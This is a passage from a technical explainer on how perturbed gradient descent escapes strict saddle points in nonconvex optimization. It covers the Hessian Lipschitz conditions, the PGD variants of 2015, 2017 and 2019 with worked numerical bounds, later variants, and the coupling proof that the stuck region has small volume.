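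One could instead define a strict saddle as a stationary point from which the loss falls quadratically in some direction. Zero meets that definition, since the loss falls as −x²/2 to the right. But GD with η = 0.1 multiplies a negative x by 0.9 at each step, so it converges to zero from every negative starting point. If the start is uniform between −1 and 1, this happens with probability one half. Musat and Boumal cite a construction by Davis and Drusvyatskiy showing that GD can converge to such a saddle from a set of positive volume when the function has only a continuous gradient.

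A continuous Hessian rules this out. If the curvature at a saddle is −γ in some direction, it stays close to −γ in that direction at all points sufficiently near the saddle. The proofs that GD avoids saddles in the limit need only this continuity. Muşat and Boumal, for example, compare each step near the saddle with its linear approximation there, which stretches displacements in the directions of negative curvature and does not stretch the rest. The proof works if the error in this approximation changes, per unit of distance, by less than a quarter of the gap between the two stretching factors. For GD with a small step size, the gap is at least ηγ, where −γ is now the negative eigenvalue closest to zero. The error is also proportional to η, so the requirement is roughly that the Hessian changes by less than γ/4 in the neighbourhood. In the running example, where γ = 1, the Hessian changes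 by 3y², so any neighbourhood with |y| below about 0.29 will do.

Continuity guarantees that such a neighbourhood exists for every strict saddle, but gives no minimum size. The size doesn't matter in a limit argument, because a trajectory that converges to the saddle ends up in the neighbourhood however small it is. Proving a time bound requires knowing how much the loss falls when GD escapes, which depends on how far the negative curvature extends.

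### How far negative curvature extends

The Hessian constant supplies this distance. Nesterov and Polyak derive the necessary inequality by an argument like the one behind the descent lemma, applied one derivative higher. If the Hessian is ρ-Lipschitz, the approximation ∇f(x) + ∇²f(x)p to the gradient at x + p has an error of at most (ρ/2)‖p‖². Adding up this error along the move gives the cubic Taylor bound:

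f(x + p) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·p + ½pᵀ∇²f(x)p + (ρ/6)‖p‖³.

Let x be a stationary point and v a unit eigenvector with eigenvalue −γ. At distance r along v, the curvature in that direction is at most −γ + ρr, so it stays negative up to a distance of at least γ/ρ. The cubic bound becomes

f(x + rv) ≤ f(x) − γr²/2 + ρr³/6,

and setting r = γ/ρ gives a decrease of at least γ³/(3ρ²).

For γ = √(ρε), the curvature tolerance in the definition of an ε-second-order stationary point, the distance is √(ε/ρ) and the guaranteed decrease is ⅓√(ε³/ρ). With ρ = 6 and ε = 0.01, these are about 0.041 and 0.00014. The saddle in the running example has a much stronger negative curvature of −1, so the curvature along the y-axis stays negative for a distance of at least 1/6. The guaranteed decrease over that distance is 1/108, or about 0.009, and the actual decrease is about 0.014.

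Moving twice as far, to r = 2γ/ρ, doubles the guaranteed decrease to 2γ³/(3ρ²), because the loss is still falling when the curvature reaches zero. No larger decrease can be guaranteed in general, because the function −γx²/2 + ρ|x|³/6 has its minima at exactly this distance from zero and decreases by exactly this amount.

If x is only approximately stationary, the same guarantees hold along whichever of v and −v does not point uphill. Wright uses this in a simple method that keeps the roles of ℓ and ρ separate:

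- If the gradient is longer than ε, take a GD step with η = 1/ℓ. This lowers the loss by at least ε²/(2ℓ).
- Otherwise, if λ_min < −γ, move a distance 2|λ_min|/ρ along the corresponding eigenvector, in the direction that doesn't point uphill. This lowers the loss by at least 2γ³/(3ρ²).

The method stops when neither case applies. The number of steps is at most (f(x₀) − f*) times the larger of 2ℓ/ε² and 3ρ²/(2γ³). For ℓ = 2, ρ = 6, ε = 0.01 and γ = √(ρε), these are 40,000 and about 3,700, so the gradient steps determine the bound. The method must find a direction of negative curvature whenever the gradient is small, a drawback that PGD avoids.

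### Why the curvature tolerance is √(ρε)

The cubic bound also explains why Nesterov and Polyak's convention pairs a slope of ε with a curvature of −√(ρε). Over a distance r = √(ε/ρ), the slope can change the loss by up to εr, the curvature by √(ρε)r²/2, and the variation in curvature by up to ρr³/6. These amounts equal 1, ½ and ⅙ times √(ε³/ρ), so the three effects are similar in size. A negative curvature much weaker than √(ρε) would guarantee only a small decrease compared with the effect of a slope that the definition already allows.

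A rough count of steps leads to the same tolerance. Near a saddle, GD with η = 1/ℓ multiplies the displacement along v by about 1 + γ/ℓ at each step, so the displacement grows by a constant factor in about ℓ/γ steps. If escaping takes about that long, up to logarithmic factors, a decrease of order γ³/ρ² averages γ⁴/(ℓρ²) per step. For γ = √(ρε) this is ε²/ℓ, the same order of decrease that the descent lemma guarantees per step when the slope is ε. Escaping saddles should then take about as many steps as descending slopes for the same total decrease in the loss.

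For a fixed ε, the leading term in the number of steps, ℓ(f(x₀) − f*)/ε², does not depend on ρ. But ρ helps determine which points count as approximate local minima. A saddle with curvature −γ is excluded only if ε is below γ²/ρ, so excluding it takes on the order of ℓρ²(f(x₀) − f*)/γ⁴ steps. Doubling ρ quadruples that number, and halving γ multiplies it by sixteen.

Overestimating ρ also weakens the target, even though any number above the smallest valid ρ still satisfies the Lipschitz condition. In the running example with ε = 0.01, using ρ = 9.6 instead of 6 lowers the minimum acceptable curvature from −0.245 to −0.310.

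### What fails without a bound on the Hessian's changes

A Lipschitz gradient alone cannot guarantee any particular decrease, even where the curvature is strongly negative. Consider a function of one variable whose second derivative is −1 for |x| < w and 1 for |x| > w, with f(0) = 0 and zero slope at x = 0. Integrating twice gives

- f(x) = −x²/2 for |x| ≤ w,
- f(x) = (|x| − 2w)²/2 − w² for |x| ≥ w.

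The gradient is Lipschitz with ℓ = 1 for every w > 0, and the curvature at zero is −1, the most negative value that ℓ = 1 allows. But the minima, at ±2w, have loss −w². Leaving zero can therefore lower the loss by at most w², which is one millionth for w = 0.001 and approaches zero as w does.

The example also works without the sudden jump, if the second derivative instead rises steadily from −1 at zero to 1 at |x| = 2w and stays at 1 beyond that. The Hessian is then continuous and Lipschitz, with ρ = 1/w. The minima are still at ±2w, and the available decrease is 2w²/3, which equals the cubic bound's 2γ³/(3ρ²) with γ = 1. Lee and colleagues' theorem applies for every w > 0, so GD from a random start almost surely avoids zero. But the available decrease shrinks to zero with w, so no positive lower bound on it holds for every w. A continuous Hessian is therefore enough for the limit theorem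 but not for a time bound.

A single stationary point of this kind does little harm, since GD soon reaches a nearby minimum and the loss was already almost as low as it could get. Losses of many variables are harder because GD may encounter one saddle after another. The total decrease available is f(x₀) − f*, so the time bound relies on each escape lowering the loss by some minimum amount. If that minimum is 0.01, GD can make at most 100 escapes per unit of loss, and if it is one millionth, at most a million. Without a bound on ρ, no minimum decrease is guaranteed, so the number of escapes has no limit.

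The escape proof also needs ρ to keep GD's behaviour near a saddle predictable. Arora and Khodak's version follows two runs of GD that start close together, and approximates the Hessian by its value at the saddle. If both runs stay within a distance S of the saddle, that approximation is off by at most ρS. With no bound on ρ, the curvature could change completely within that distance.

When ε is large, however, a Lipschitz gradient is enough to guarantee the curvature condition. No eigenvalue of the Hessian can be below −ℓ, so if ε ≥ ℓ²/ρ, then √(ρε) ≥ ℓ and every point satisfies λ_min ≥ −√(ρε). Plain GD then finds an ε-second-order stationary point within the first-order time bound. For this reason, Jin and colleagues state their 2017 theorem only for ε ≤ ℓ²/ρ. In the running example on the strip, ℓ²/ρ is 2/3, and at that tolerance the saddle itself counts as an ε-second-order stationary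 point.

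## The perturbed gradient descent algorithm and its guarantee

For tolerances below ℓ²/ρ, plain GD can stall at points that fail the curvature condition. PGD adds random vectors to escape these points. Three versions, from 2015, 2017 and 2019, differ in how large the vectors are and when PGD adds them.

### Noise of fixed length at every step

Ge and colleagues assume that the user has only a stochastic gradient g(x), whose average is ∇f(x) and whose error never exceeds some fixed length. Their 2015 method works as follows:

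1. Choose a small step size η and a number of steps of order 1/η².
2. At the current point x, compute a stochastic gradient g(x).
3. Draw a vector n uniformly from the unit sphere, so that n has length one and a random direction.
4. Move to x − η(g(x) + n) and return to step 2.

The guarantee covers (α, γ, ε, δ)-strict-saddle losses, where the letters are, in order, the thresholds for upward curvature around a minimum, negative curvature, slope and distance to a minimum. The loss must also be bounded and have a Lipschitz gradient and Hessian. If the step size η is small enough, then with high probability the method ends within a distance of order √η, ignoring logarithmic factors, of a local minimum. Halving that distance requires dividing η by four and taking 16 times as many steps.

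The distance to the minimum doesn't shrink to zero, because the noise has length one even next to the minimum and keeps moving the iterate around it. Ge and colleagues suggest reducing η gradually once the method is close, since the loss is convex there and the standard theory of stochastic gradients applies.

The weakness of this result is its dependence on dimension. The step count includes a factor polynomial in d, 1/α, 1/γ, 1/ε, 1/δ and the smoothness constants, which Ge and colleagues leave unstated for simplicity. Jin and colleagues report that in 2016 Levy used normalised gradient descent to reduce the power of d from at least four to three, but d³ is still 10¹⁸ for a million parameters.

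### One perturbation, a wait and a test

The 2017 version of Jin and colleagues uses exact gradients and adds noise only when the gradient is small. The user supplies ℓ, ρ, the tolerance ε, a permitted probability of failure δ (no longer a distance) and an upper bound Δ on f(x₀) − f*. These determine everything else, apart from a small constant c:

- the logarithmic factor χ = 3 max{log(dℓΔ/(cε²δ)), 4};
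- the step size η = c/ℓ;
- the noise radius r = √c·ε/(χ²ℓ);
- the gradient threshold √c·ε/χ²;
- the waiting time χℓ/(c²√(ρε));
- the required decrease (c/χ³)√(ε³/ρ).

The method then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient. If it is longer than the threshold, or if the last perturbation is more recent than the waiting time, take an ordinary GD step.
2. Otherwise, save the current point, add a vector drawn uniformly from the ball of radius r, and continue with GD.
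3. When the waiting time is over, compare the loss with its value at the saved point. If it has fallen by less than the required decrease, stop and return the saved point. If not, carry on.

Step 3 tests the curvature without computing it. If λ_min at the saved point were below −√(ρε), the loss would almost certainly have fallen by the required amount during the wait. A smaller decrease is therefore evidence that the saved point satisfies the curvature condition, and step 1 already established that its gradient is small. Both checks apply to the saved point, so the method returns it rather than the current point.

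One can draw a perturbation uniformly from a d-dimensional ball of radius r by rescaling a Gaussian vector to length one and multiplying it by rU^{1/d}, where U is uniform between 0 and 1. When d is a million, U^{1/d} is almost always within 0.00001 of 1. Nearly every perturbation therefore has length almost exactly r, and its component along any given direction is typically about r/√d.

For ε ≤ ℓ²/ρ, the method returns an ε-second-order stationary point with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps is at most a constant times

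(ℓ(f(x₀) − f*)/ε²) · log⁴(dℓΔ/(ε²δ)).

The theorem asserts only that some c is small enough, without giving its value, so one cannot turn this bound into a number.

The result also covers strict-saddle losses. If such a loss has thresholds θ for slope, γ for negative curvature and ζ for distance to a minimum, running the method with ε equal to the smaller of θ and γ²/ρ returns a point within ζ of a local minimum. In the running example, θ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ρ = 6, so ε = 0.01. If the loss is also strongly convex near its minima, plain GD can continue from that point. Each further halving of the distance then takes a fixed number of steps, whereas in the 2015 analysis each halving multiplies the total number of steps by 16.

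### Gaussian noise at every step

In 2019, Jin and colleagues returned to adding noise at every step, which removes the thresholds, the wait and the test:

1. Compute the gradient ∇f(x).
2. Draw a vector ξ whose d coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance r²/d, so that the average of ‖ξ‖² is r².
3. Move to x − η(∇f(x) + ξ) and repeat.

This is close to the 2015 method, but the noise has length of order ε instead of order one, up to logarithmic factors. The noise can be Gaussian or follow any other distribution in which very large values are rare enough and the variance is above some minimum in every direction. Noise that left out a direction could miss the only one in which the loss falls.

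The update also resembles Langevin dynamics, a method for drawing random points with probability proportional to e^{−βf(x)}, where 1/β acts as a temperature. Langevin noise is normally much larger, so the method can escape local minima too. Equating the two formulas for the noise gives PGD a temperature of ηr²/(2d), which shrinks as d grows. At such low temperatures, Langevin sampling can take a number of steps exponential in d. PGD can find a local minimum, but in the worst case it has no realistic chance of leaving a poor one for a better one.

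### What the main theorem promises

The theorem for the Gaussian version assumes that f has an ℓ-Lipschitz gradient and a ρ-Lipschitz Hessian. For any ε and δ above zero, with η of order 1/ℓ and r of order ε up to logarithms, PGD visits an ε-second-order stationary point at least once within

Õ(ℓ(f(x₀) − f*)/ε²)

steps, with probability at least 1 − δ. The Õ leaves out constants and powers of the logarithms of d, ℓ, ρ, 1/ε, 1/δ and f(x₀) − f*. Apart from these, the bound is the same as the one for plain GD to reach an ε-first-order stationary point.

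The probability is only over the random vectors that PGD draws. The starting point can be anywhere, including exactly on a saddle, while Lee and colleagues' theorem for plain GD requires a random start.

The theorem guarantees that the algorithm visits an approximate local minimum at least once, but the last point may not be one. Checking the length of the gradient at each step isn't enough to identify an approximate local minimum, because the gradient can be just as small at a saddle point. The 2017 version of the algorithm uses a stopping test to identify one.

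For the Gaussian version, Jin and colleagues offer a different remedy. If PGD runs for twice as long, half of the points it visits are ε-second-order stationary, so a point chosen at random from the run qualifies with at least constant probability. However, δ no longer controls the chance of success, because the random choice may fail half the time even if the run goes well. With ten independent choices, the chance that none qualifies is below one in a thousand, but the user still has to estimate λ_min at each point to find out which ones do.

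The logarithmic dependence on d comes from the random direction of the noise. A perturbation of length r typically has a component of only r/√d along the direction of negative curvature. GD then multiplies that component by a constant factor at every step, so growing it by a factor of √d takes a number of steps proportional to log d. In 2017, Jin and colleagues conjectured that at least one factor of log d is unavoidable. They reasoned that PGD can also find the leading eigenvector of a matrix, and the best known methods for that problem have a factor of log d in their running time.

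### A worked example

To make their proof easier to follow, Jin and colleagues also analysed a simplified form of the 2017 method. It adds a perturbation whenever the gradient is at most ε and the last perturbation is far enough in the past, but it has no stopping test. Within T steps, at least half of the points it visits are ε-second-order stationary, with probability at least 1 − δ. The parameters are:

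- the step size η = 1/ℓ;
- the noise radius r = ε/(400ι³), where the perturbation is η times a vector drawn uniformly from the ball of radius r;
- the waiting time ιℓ/√(ρε);
- the logarithmic factor ι, of order log(dℓ(f(x₀) − f*)/(ρεδ)).

The total in the proof simplifies to T = 400ι⁴ℓ(f(x₀) − f*)/ε². The paper leaves the constant in ι open, but the proof needs only that ι be large enough to satisfy

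(Tℓ√d/√(ρε)) · ι² · 2^{8−ι} ≤ δ,

and one can solve this numerically.

If ℓ = ρ = f(x₀) − f* = 1, ε = δ = 0.01 and d = 10⁶, then T = 4 × 10⁶ι⁴ and the condition becomes 2^ι ≥ 1.024 × 10¹⁵ι⁶. The smallest solution above 1 is about 88.7. The first row of the table rounds this up to 89, and each later row changes one input and rounds ι up the same way.

| Input | ι | Wait in steps | Noise radius r | Total T |
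|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 10⁶, ε = δ = 0.01 | 89 | 890 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| d = 10 | 80 | 800 | 4.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| d = 10¹² | 100 | 1,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| δ = 10⁻⁶ | 104 | 1,040 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| ε = 0.001 | 98 | 3,099 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² | 3.7 × 10¹⁶ |

The total scales as the theorem states. Going from a million parameters to a trillion multiplies it by only 1.6, whereas a bound proportional to d⁴ would grow by a factor of 10²⁴. The increase is small because a displacement along a direction with curvature −√(ρε) doubles at least ι times during the wait. A million times as many dimensions makes the typical starting component 1,000 times smaller, so ten more doublings make up the difference, and an eleventh covers the slightly longer run. A much smaller δ adds little to the total for the same reason. Dividing ε by ten multiplies the total by about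 150, of which a factor of 100 comes from the 1/ε² in the bound.

The constants make the PGD bound far larger than the bound for plain GD. As Jin and colleagues state it, the first-order bound for plain GD is 10,000 steps, or 20,000 with the missing factor of 2. At a million steps per second, GD would finish within 0.02 seconds, while the PGD bound allows about eight years. The PGD bound is nearly as large for ten parameters, so the number of dimensions isn't the cause.

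Most of the excess comes from how little progress the proof can guarantee. With these inputs, the proof guarantees a decrease in the loss of only about 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ for each wait at a saddle. The cubic Taylor bound guarantees that some nearby point has a loss lower by about 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, roughly ten million times as much.

An actual run can be far shorter than the theorem's bound. Suppose PGD starts exactly at the saddle of the running example, with ℓ = 2, ρ = 6, d = 2 and ε = δ = 0.01. The formulas give ι = 77, a wait of 629 steps, perturbations of length at most 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ and a total of 7.0 × 10¹³ steps. Suppose also that the first perturbation moves y to 10⁻¹¹. Each step then multiplies y by about 1.5, and GD reaches an ε-second-order stationary point near one of the minima after 65 steps. The theorem is therefore good evidence about how the running time grows with d and ε, but it is a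 poor estimate of the running time.

The settings used in the proof are also impractical. With a million parameters, a perturbation of length 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ changes each one by about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Single-precision numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so the computer would round the perturbation away for any parameter of that size. The Gaussian version has even worse constants. Its step size in the proof is 1/(ι⁹ℓ), and substituting its settings into the formula for the total gives a factor of ι¹⁵. The paper gives ι⁹, but the Õ notation hides the difference.

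### Later variants

Researchers have since changed the shape of the noise, its size and the setting in which the method runs.

A uniform perturbation is as likely to move the method back towards where it has been as away from it. In *Escaping Saddle Points Efficiently with Occupation-Time-Adapted Perturbations*, Guo, Han and colleagues (2020) bias the perturbation towards the less visited side. For each coordinate, L is the number of earlier points below the current value and R is the number above it. The method moves the coordinate down with probability w(R)/(w(L) + w(R)), where w is an increasing function.

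Guo and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = x³, where GD approaches zero from the right and only a push to the left helps. After 1,000 steps, L = 0 and R = 1,000. With w(n) = 1 + n, the push goes left with probability 1001/1002, compared with one half for PGD. This saddle isn't strict, so the PGD theorem doesn't cover it. For strict saddles, they proved the same bound as for PGD up to a constant factor, so the evidence that their method improves on PGD is experimental.

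The networks in those experiments had one hidden layer and were trained on small images from two standard datasets. When the initial weights were centred on zero, the new method and PGD both made progress. When they were centred on −1, the new method still made progress but SGD stalled, and on one dataset PGD's training curve was almost identical to SGD's. The networks were small, and the second starting point was deliberately bad. Frye and colleagues' work on gradient-flat regions also suggests that a plateau in the loss is weak evidence of a strict saddle.

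**Much smaller perturbations.** Ma, Liang and Fattahi (2025) proved in *Implicit Regularization of Infinitesimally-perturbed Gradient Descent Toward Low-dimensional Solutions* that the noise radius can be arbitrarily small. Reducing it to s adds a term proportional to log⁴(1/s) to the logarithmic factor in the number of steps. Their algorithm differs from the 2017 one only in its smaller noise radius, longer wait and smaller required decrease.

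They want less noise because the usual amount can spoil the solution. They consider matrix sensing, the problem of recovering a low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements. In one experiment, the true matrix was 20 × 20 with rank 3. PGD recovered it when the model allowed rank 3, but when the model allowed rank 4, PGD settled on a matrix of too high a rank, with a large error. A random perturbation pushes PGD off the saddle but also away from the low-rank matrices. They estimate that PGD may need on the order of ε^{−3/2} perturbations of length about ε/ℓ, which together could move it a distance of order ε^{−1/2}/ℓ. This distance grows as the tolerance ε shrinks.

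In Ma and colleagues' experiments, a radius of 10⁻¹⁵ was enough, which is close to the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic. They therefore suggest that their method can model plain GD as computers run it. That may often be reasonable, but rounding errors are not random vectors with a component in every direction, and on Du and colleagues' chain of saddles they trap GD.

In *Convergence Analysis of Noisy Distributed Gradient Descent for Non-convex Optimization* (Qin, Cantoni and Pu, 2025), a network of m agents tries to minimise a sum of losses without a central computer. Each agent has access only to its own term in the sum. At each step, an agent replaces its copy of x with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' copies, then subtracts a step size times its own gradient plus Gaussian noise. The noise helps the agents leave saddle points but also drives their copies apart,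 so the proof has to control both effects.

Qin and colleagues showed that, with high probability, every agent ends close to a local minimum of the total loss and close to the average of all the copies. Their result requires a condition similar to the strict saddle property of 2015 and a limit on how much the agents' gradients can differ. The number of steps is not exponential in the dimension, but it grows steeply with the required accuracy. The distance to a minimum is proportional to the square root of the step size. The step size is proportional to κ^{−1/2}, where κ is a confidence parameter, and the number of steps grows as κ⁷. Halving the guaranteed distance therefore requires 16 times the κ and about 270 million times as many steps.

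## The proof that a small random step is enough

The guarantee for PGD depends on one claim about saddles. If the gradient at a point is small and λ_min is −√(ρε) or lower, a small random step followed by ordinary GD almost always lowers the loss by a fixed amount within a fixed time. In 2019, Jin and colleagues gave a fairly short proof of this for the simplified algorithm in the worked example above.

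Write x̃ for the point where PGD adds the perturbation. The step size is η = 1/ℓ, and four other quantities appear throughout the proof. All of them depend on the logarithmic factor ι:

- R = ε/(400ι³ℓ) is the radius of the perturbation ball, the ball around x̃ from which PGD draws its new starting point.
- W = ιℓ/√(ρε) is the number of GD steps in the wait after a perturbation.
- F = √(ε³/ρ)/(50ι³) is the decrease in the loss that counts as an escape.
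- S = √(ε/ρ)/(4ι) is a distance from x̃ within which the Hessian is nearly constant.

The stuck region consists of the points in the perturbation ball from which W steps of GD lower the loss by less than F. The proof has to show that this region takes up a tiny share of the ball.

### An exactly quadratic saddle

One can calculate the stuck region directly for a quadratic loss. In slides on their 2017 result, Jin and colleagues use f(x, y) = x²/2 − y²/2, the running example without its y⁴ term. As in the earlier quadratic case, each GD step multiplies x by 1 − η and y by 1 + η. In general, a step multiplies a component with curvature −γ by 1 + ηγ.

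After t steps from (x₀, y₀), the loss has fallen by

½x₀²(1 − (1 − η)^{2t}) + ½y₀²((1 + η)^{2t} − 1).

The first term never exceeds ½x₀², but the second grows exponentially unless y₀ is zero. Suppose η = 1/2 and the starting point is drawn from a disc of radius 0.01 around the saddle. In 20 steps GD multiplies y by about 3,325. If a decrease of 0.01 counts as an escape, GD escapes in that time when |y₀| is above roughly 0.00004. The starting points that remain stuck form a strip along the x-axis that covers about 0.5 per cent of the disc. Ten more steps make the strip 58 times narrower and reduce its share to about 0.01 per cent.

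With three variables and one downward direction, the strip becomes a thin flat disc. When the Hessian varies, the disc bends. For example, in two variables, adding x²y to the quadratic loss changes neither the gradient nor the Hessian at the origin. But with η = 1/2, the nearby starting points from which GD converges to the saddle now lie close to the curve y = 0.4x² instead of on the x-axis.

In 2017, Jin and colleagues compared the bent region in three dimensions to a thin pancake. Its shape can be very complicated in high dimensions, but their proof only needs to bound its thickness along the direction of most negative curvature. They note that a cruder approximation, enclosing the region in a flat slab thick enough to contain the bends, loses polynomial factors in the dimension d.

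### If the loss barely falls, GD barely moves

The first step of the 2019 proof shows that a stuck run stays close to its starting point. A GD step has length η‖∇f(x_s)‖, so the descent lemma gives

‖x_{s+1} − x_s‖² = η²‖∇f(x_s)‖² ≤ 2η(f(x_s) − f(x_{s+1})).

A step can therefore be long only if it lowers the loss. To go from single steps to a whole run, the proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that the square of a sum of t numbers is at most t times the sum of their squares. Applying it to the lengths of the first t steps gives, for every τ ≤ t,

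‖x_τ − x₀‖² ≤ t · Σ‖x_{s+1} − x_s‖² ≤ 2ηt(f(x₀) − f(x_t)).

The last inequality holds because the decreases at each step add up to the total decrease. For example, if η = 1/2 and the loss falls by only 0.0001 in 100 steps, GD has stayed within 0.1 of its starting point the whole time.

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan called this "improve or localize" in *Accelerated Gradient Descent Escapes Saddle Points Faster than Gradient Descent* (2017) and presented it as a general framework for analysing nonconvex methods. The 2019 proof is simpler than the original 2017 proof mostly because it uses this idea.

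A stuck run lowers the loss by less than F in W steps, so it moves at most √(2ηWF) from its starting point. With the values above, this equals √(ε/ρ)/(5ι), or 0.8S. The starting point is within R of x̃, and R is at most S/100, so the run stays within S of x̃ for the whole wait. This means that a run that gets further than S from x̃ during the wait has lowered the loss by at least F.

This step uses the descent lemma, so it needs a Lipschitz gradient and a step size of at most 1/ℓ. If the step size is too large, GD can move a long way without lowering the loss. In the running example with η = 2 and y = 1, for instance, it flips x back and forth.

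### Two nearby runs cannot both get stuck

The second step uses the negative curvature. In the quadratic case, one can follow a single run and show that its component along the downward direction grows. This is harder here because x̃ is usually not exactly stationary. The gradient at x̃ can have norm ε, so one step of GD can move the iterate by ηε, which is 400ι³ times the radius of the perturbation ball. This movement might add to the random component or cancel it.

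The proof removes the effect of this gradient by comparing two runs of GD. Let H be the Hessian at x̃, let −γ be its smallest eigenvalue, with γ ≥ √(ρε), and let v be a unit eigenvector for −γ. The runs start from two points a₀ and b₀ in the perturbation ball that differ only along v, so that a₀ − b₀ = h₀v for some h₀ > 0. The gradient is almost the same in both runs, so subtracting one run from the other mostly cancels it and leaves the effect of the curvature, which pushes the runs apart.

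The claim is that if h₀ is greater than

h = 4S/2^ι,

then at least one of the two runs lowers the loss by F or more within W steps. The running example shows why the claim is about "at least one". If one run starts at the saddle itself and the other at (0, 10⁻⁵), the first never moves and the second escapes. If they start at (0, −10⁻⁵) and (0, 10⁻⁵), both escape, in opposite directions.

To prove the claim, suppose that both runs get stuck. By the previous step, both stay within S of x̃, so they are never more than 2S apart. The proof then shows that they must move more than 2S apart, which is a contradiction.

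Write D_t = a_t − b_t for the difference after t steps. Subtracting the two GD updates gives

D_{t+1} = D_t − η(∇f(a_t) − ∇f(b_t)).

The difference between the gradients equals the average Hessian on the line segment from b_t to a_t, multiplied by D_t. Write this average as H + E_t, where E_t measures how far it is from the Hessian at x̃. Then

D_{t+1} = (I − ηH)D_t − ηE_tD_t.

If the loss were exactly quadratic, E_t would be zero and the difference would be P_t = (1 + ηγ)^t h₀v. In general, D_t = P_t − Q_t, where the error is

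Q_t = η Σ_{τ<t} (I − ηH)^{t−1−τ} E_τD_τ.

Each step τ adds a new error ηE_τD_τ, and the remaining steps can amplify it. The proof shows by induction that Q_t is never more than half as long as P_t. This is true at the start, since Q₀ = 0. If it is true up to step t, the next step follows from three bounds:

1. Both runs are within S of x̃, and so is the segment between them. The Hessian Lipschitz condition then gives ‖E_τ‖ ≤ ρS.
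2. The eigenvalues of H lie between −γ and ℓ, and η = 1/ℓ, so the eigenvalues of I − ηH lie between 0 and 1 + ηγ. Applying this matrix k times therefore stretches a vector by a factor of at most (1 + ηγ)^k.
3. By the induction assumption, ‖D_τ‖ ≤ 2‖P_τ‖ = 2(1 + ηγ)^τh₀ for every τ up to t.

Together these make each term in Q_{t+1}, including the factor η, at most 2ηρS(1 + ηγ)^t h₀. There are t + 1 terms, which is at most W, so

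‖Q_{t+1}‖ ≤ 2ηρSW · ‖P_{t+1}‖.

The values of S and W make 2ηρSW equal to ½, which completes the induction. The error has more time to build up over a longer wait, so S shrinks in proportion to 1/ι while W grows in proportion to ι.

At the end of the wait, D_W is at least half as long as P_W. Since γ ≥ √(ρε) and (1 + z)^{1/z} ≥ 2 for any z between 0 and 1, the growth factor (1 + ηγ)^W is at least 2^ι. The distance between the runs is therefore at least ½ · 2^ι · h₀, which is more than 2S because h₀ > 4S/2^ι. This contradicts the assumption that both runs get stuck.

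The escape argument uses the Hessian Lipschitz condition only to bound E_τ, but fails without that bound. In the earlier one-variable example, with curvature −1 at zero and minima at ±2w, two runs that start on opposite sides of zero can each lower the loss by at most w². For any fixed F, both runs are therefore stuck if w is small enough.

The threshold on γ matters too. If the curvature were −√(ρε)/10 and √(ρε) were much smaller than ℓ, the difference between the two runs would grow by a factor of only about 2^{ι/7} during the wait, and the runs might still be close together at the end.

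### Why the stuck region has a small volume

On any straight line through the perturbation ball parallel to v, any two stuck points are at most h apart, since otherwise at least one of them would escape. The stuck region therefore covers a length of at most h on each such line.

To turn this thickness into a volume, add up the lengths over all the lines. The lines that pass through the ball cross the plane perpendicular to v in a (d − 1)-dimensional ball of the same radius R. Write V_k for the volume of a k-dimensional ball of radius one. The stuck region then has volume at most h · V_{d−1}R^{d−1}, while the perturbation ball has volume V_dR^d. PGD draws its starting point uniformly from the ball, so the chance that it gets stuck is at most

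(h/R) · (V_{d−1}/V_d) ≤ (h/R) · √(d/π).

This calculation does not require knowing the region's shape. The stuck interval can be at a different position on each line, so the region can bend and twist without increasing the bound.

The dimension enters through the ratio V_{d−1}/V_d, which is close to √(d/(2π)) when d is large. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to the plane through its centre perpendicular to v. A slab of fixed thickness near that plane therefore contains a larger share of the volume as d grows.

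Because h halves whenever ι increases by one, ι needs to grow only logarithmically with the ratio. The table shows the ratio and the number of extra halvings of h that would offset its increase from d = 2.

| Dimension d | V_{d−1}/V_d | Extra halvings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 6 |
| 10⁶ | 399 | 10 |
| 10¹² | 399,000 | 20 |

Each halving lengthens the wait by ℓ/√(ρε) steps. The other quantities in the bound also change slightly with ι, but only by powers of it. Substituting the values of h and R gives a chance of at most

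(ℓ√d/√(ρε)) · ι² · 2^{8−ι}

for each perturbation. In the earlier worked example with a million parameters and ι = 89, the stuck region is at most 1.8 × 10⁻³⁰ thick, inside a ball of radius 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The chance of landing in it is at most about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁷.

The bound can be extremely loose when the curvature is stronger than the threshold. In the running example with ε = δ = 0.01, where ι = 77 and the wait is 629 steps, h is about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁷. But GD with η = 1/2 multiplies a small y by 1.5 at every step, so the true stuck strip is only about 10⁻¹¹⁶ wide. If the perturbation puts y at 10⁻¹¹, the loss has fallen by F after 33 steps, and GD is further than S from the saddle after 41. PGD needs the long wait only at saddles with much weaker curvature, but it has no way to identify them in advance.

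The argument relies on the uniform distribution of the starting point, which guarantees that a region with a small volume also has a small probability. Noise without a component along v would not guarantee this.

A larger radius R makes the stuck region a smaller share of the ball's volume, but it also lets the perturbation raise the loss more. Since the gradient at x̃ has norm at most ε, a move of length R raises the loss by at most εR + ℓR²/2. The chosen radius keeps this increase below F/2, so an escaping run ends at least F/2 below the loss at x̃. Halving R doubles the bound on the chance of getting stuck, but halving h once more offsets this. This is why Ma and colleagues could make the noise arbitrarily small with a logarithmic increase in running time.

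*Faster Perturbed Stochastic Gradient Methods for Finding Local Minima* (2021) applies the same argument to stochastic methods but defines escape by how far the iterate moves instead of how much the loss falls. Two starting points that differ along the direction of most negative curvature again cannot both stay nearby, so the stuck region is thin and takes up only a small share of the ball.

### Counting the steps

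The remaining step is to show that PGD cannot keep encountering saddles indefinitely. Suppose it has not yet visited an ε-second-order stationary point. Then at every point so far, either the gradient norm exceeds ε, or it is at most ε and λ_min is below −√(ρε).

- At a point with a large gradient, one GD step lowers the loss by at least ε²/(2ℓ).
- At a saddle, a successful perturbation lowers the loss by at least F/2 over W steps. This averages F/(2W) = ε²/(100ι⁴ℓ) per step.

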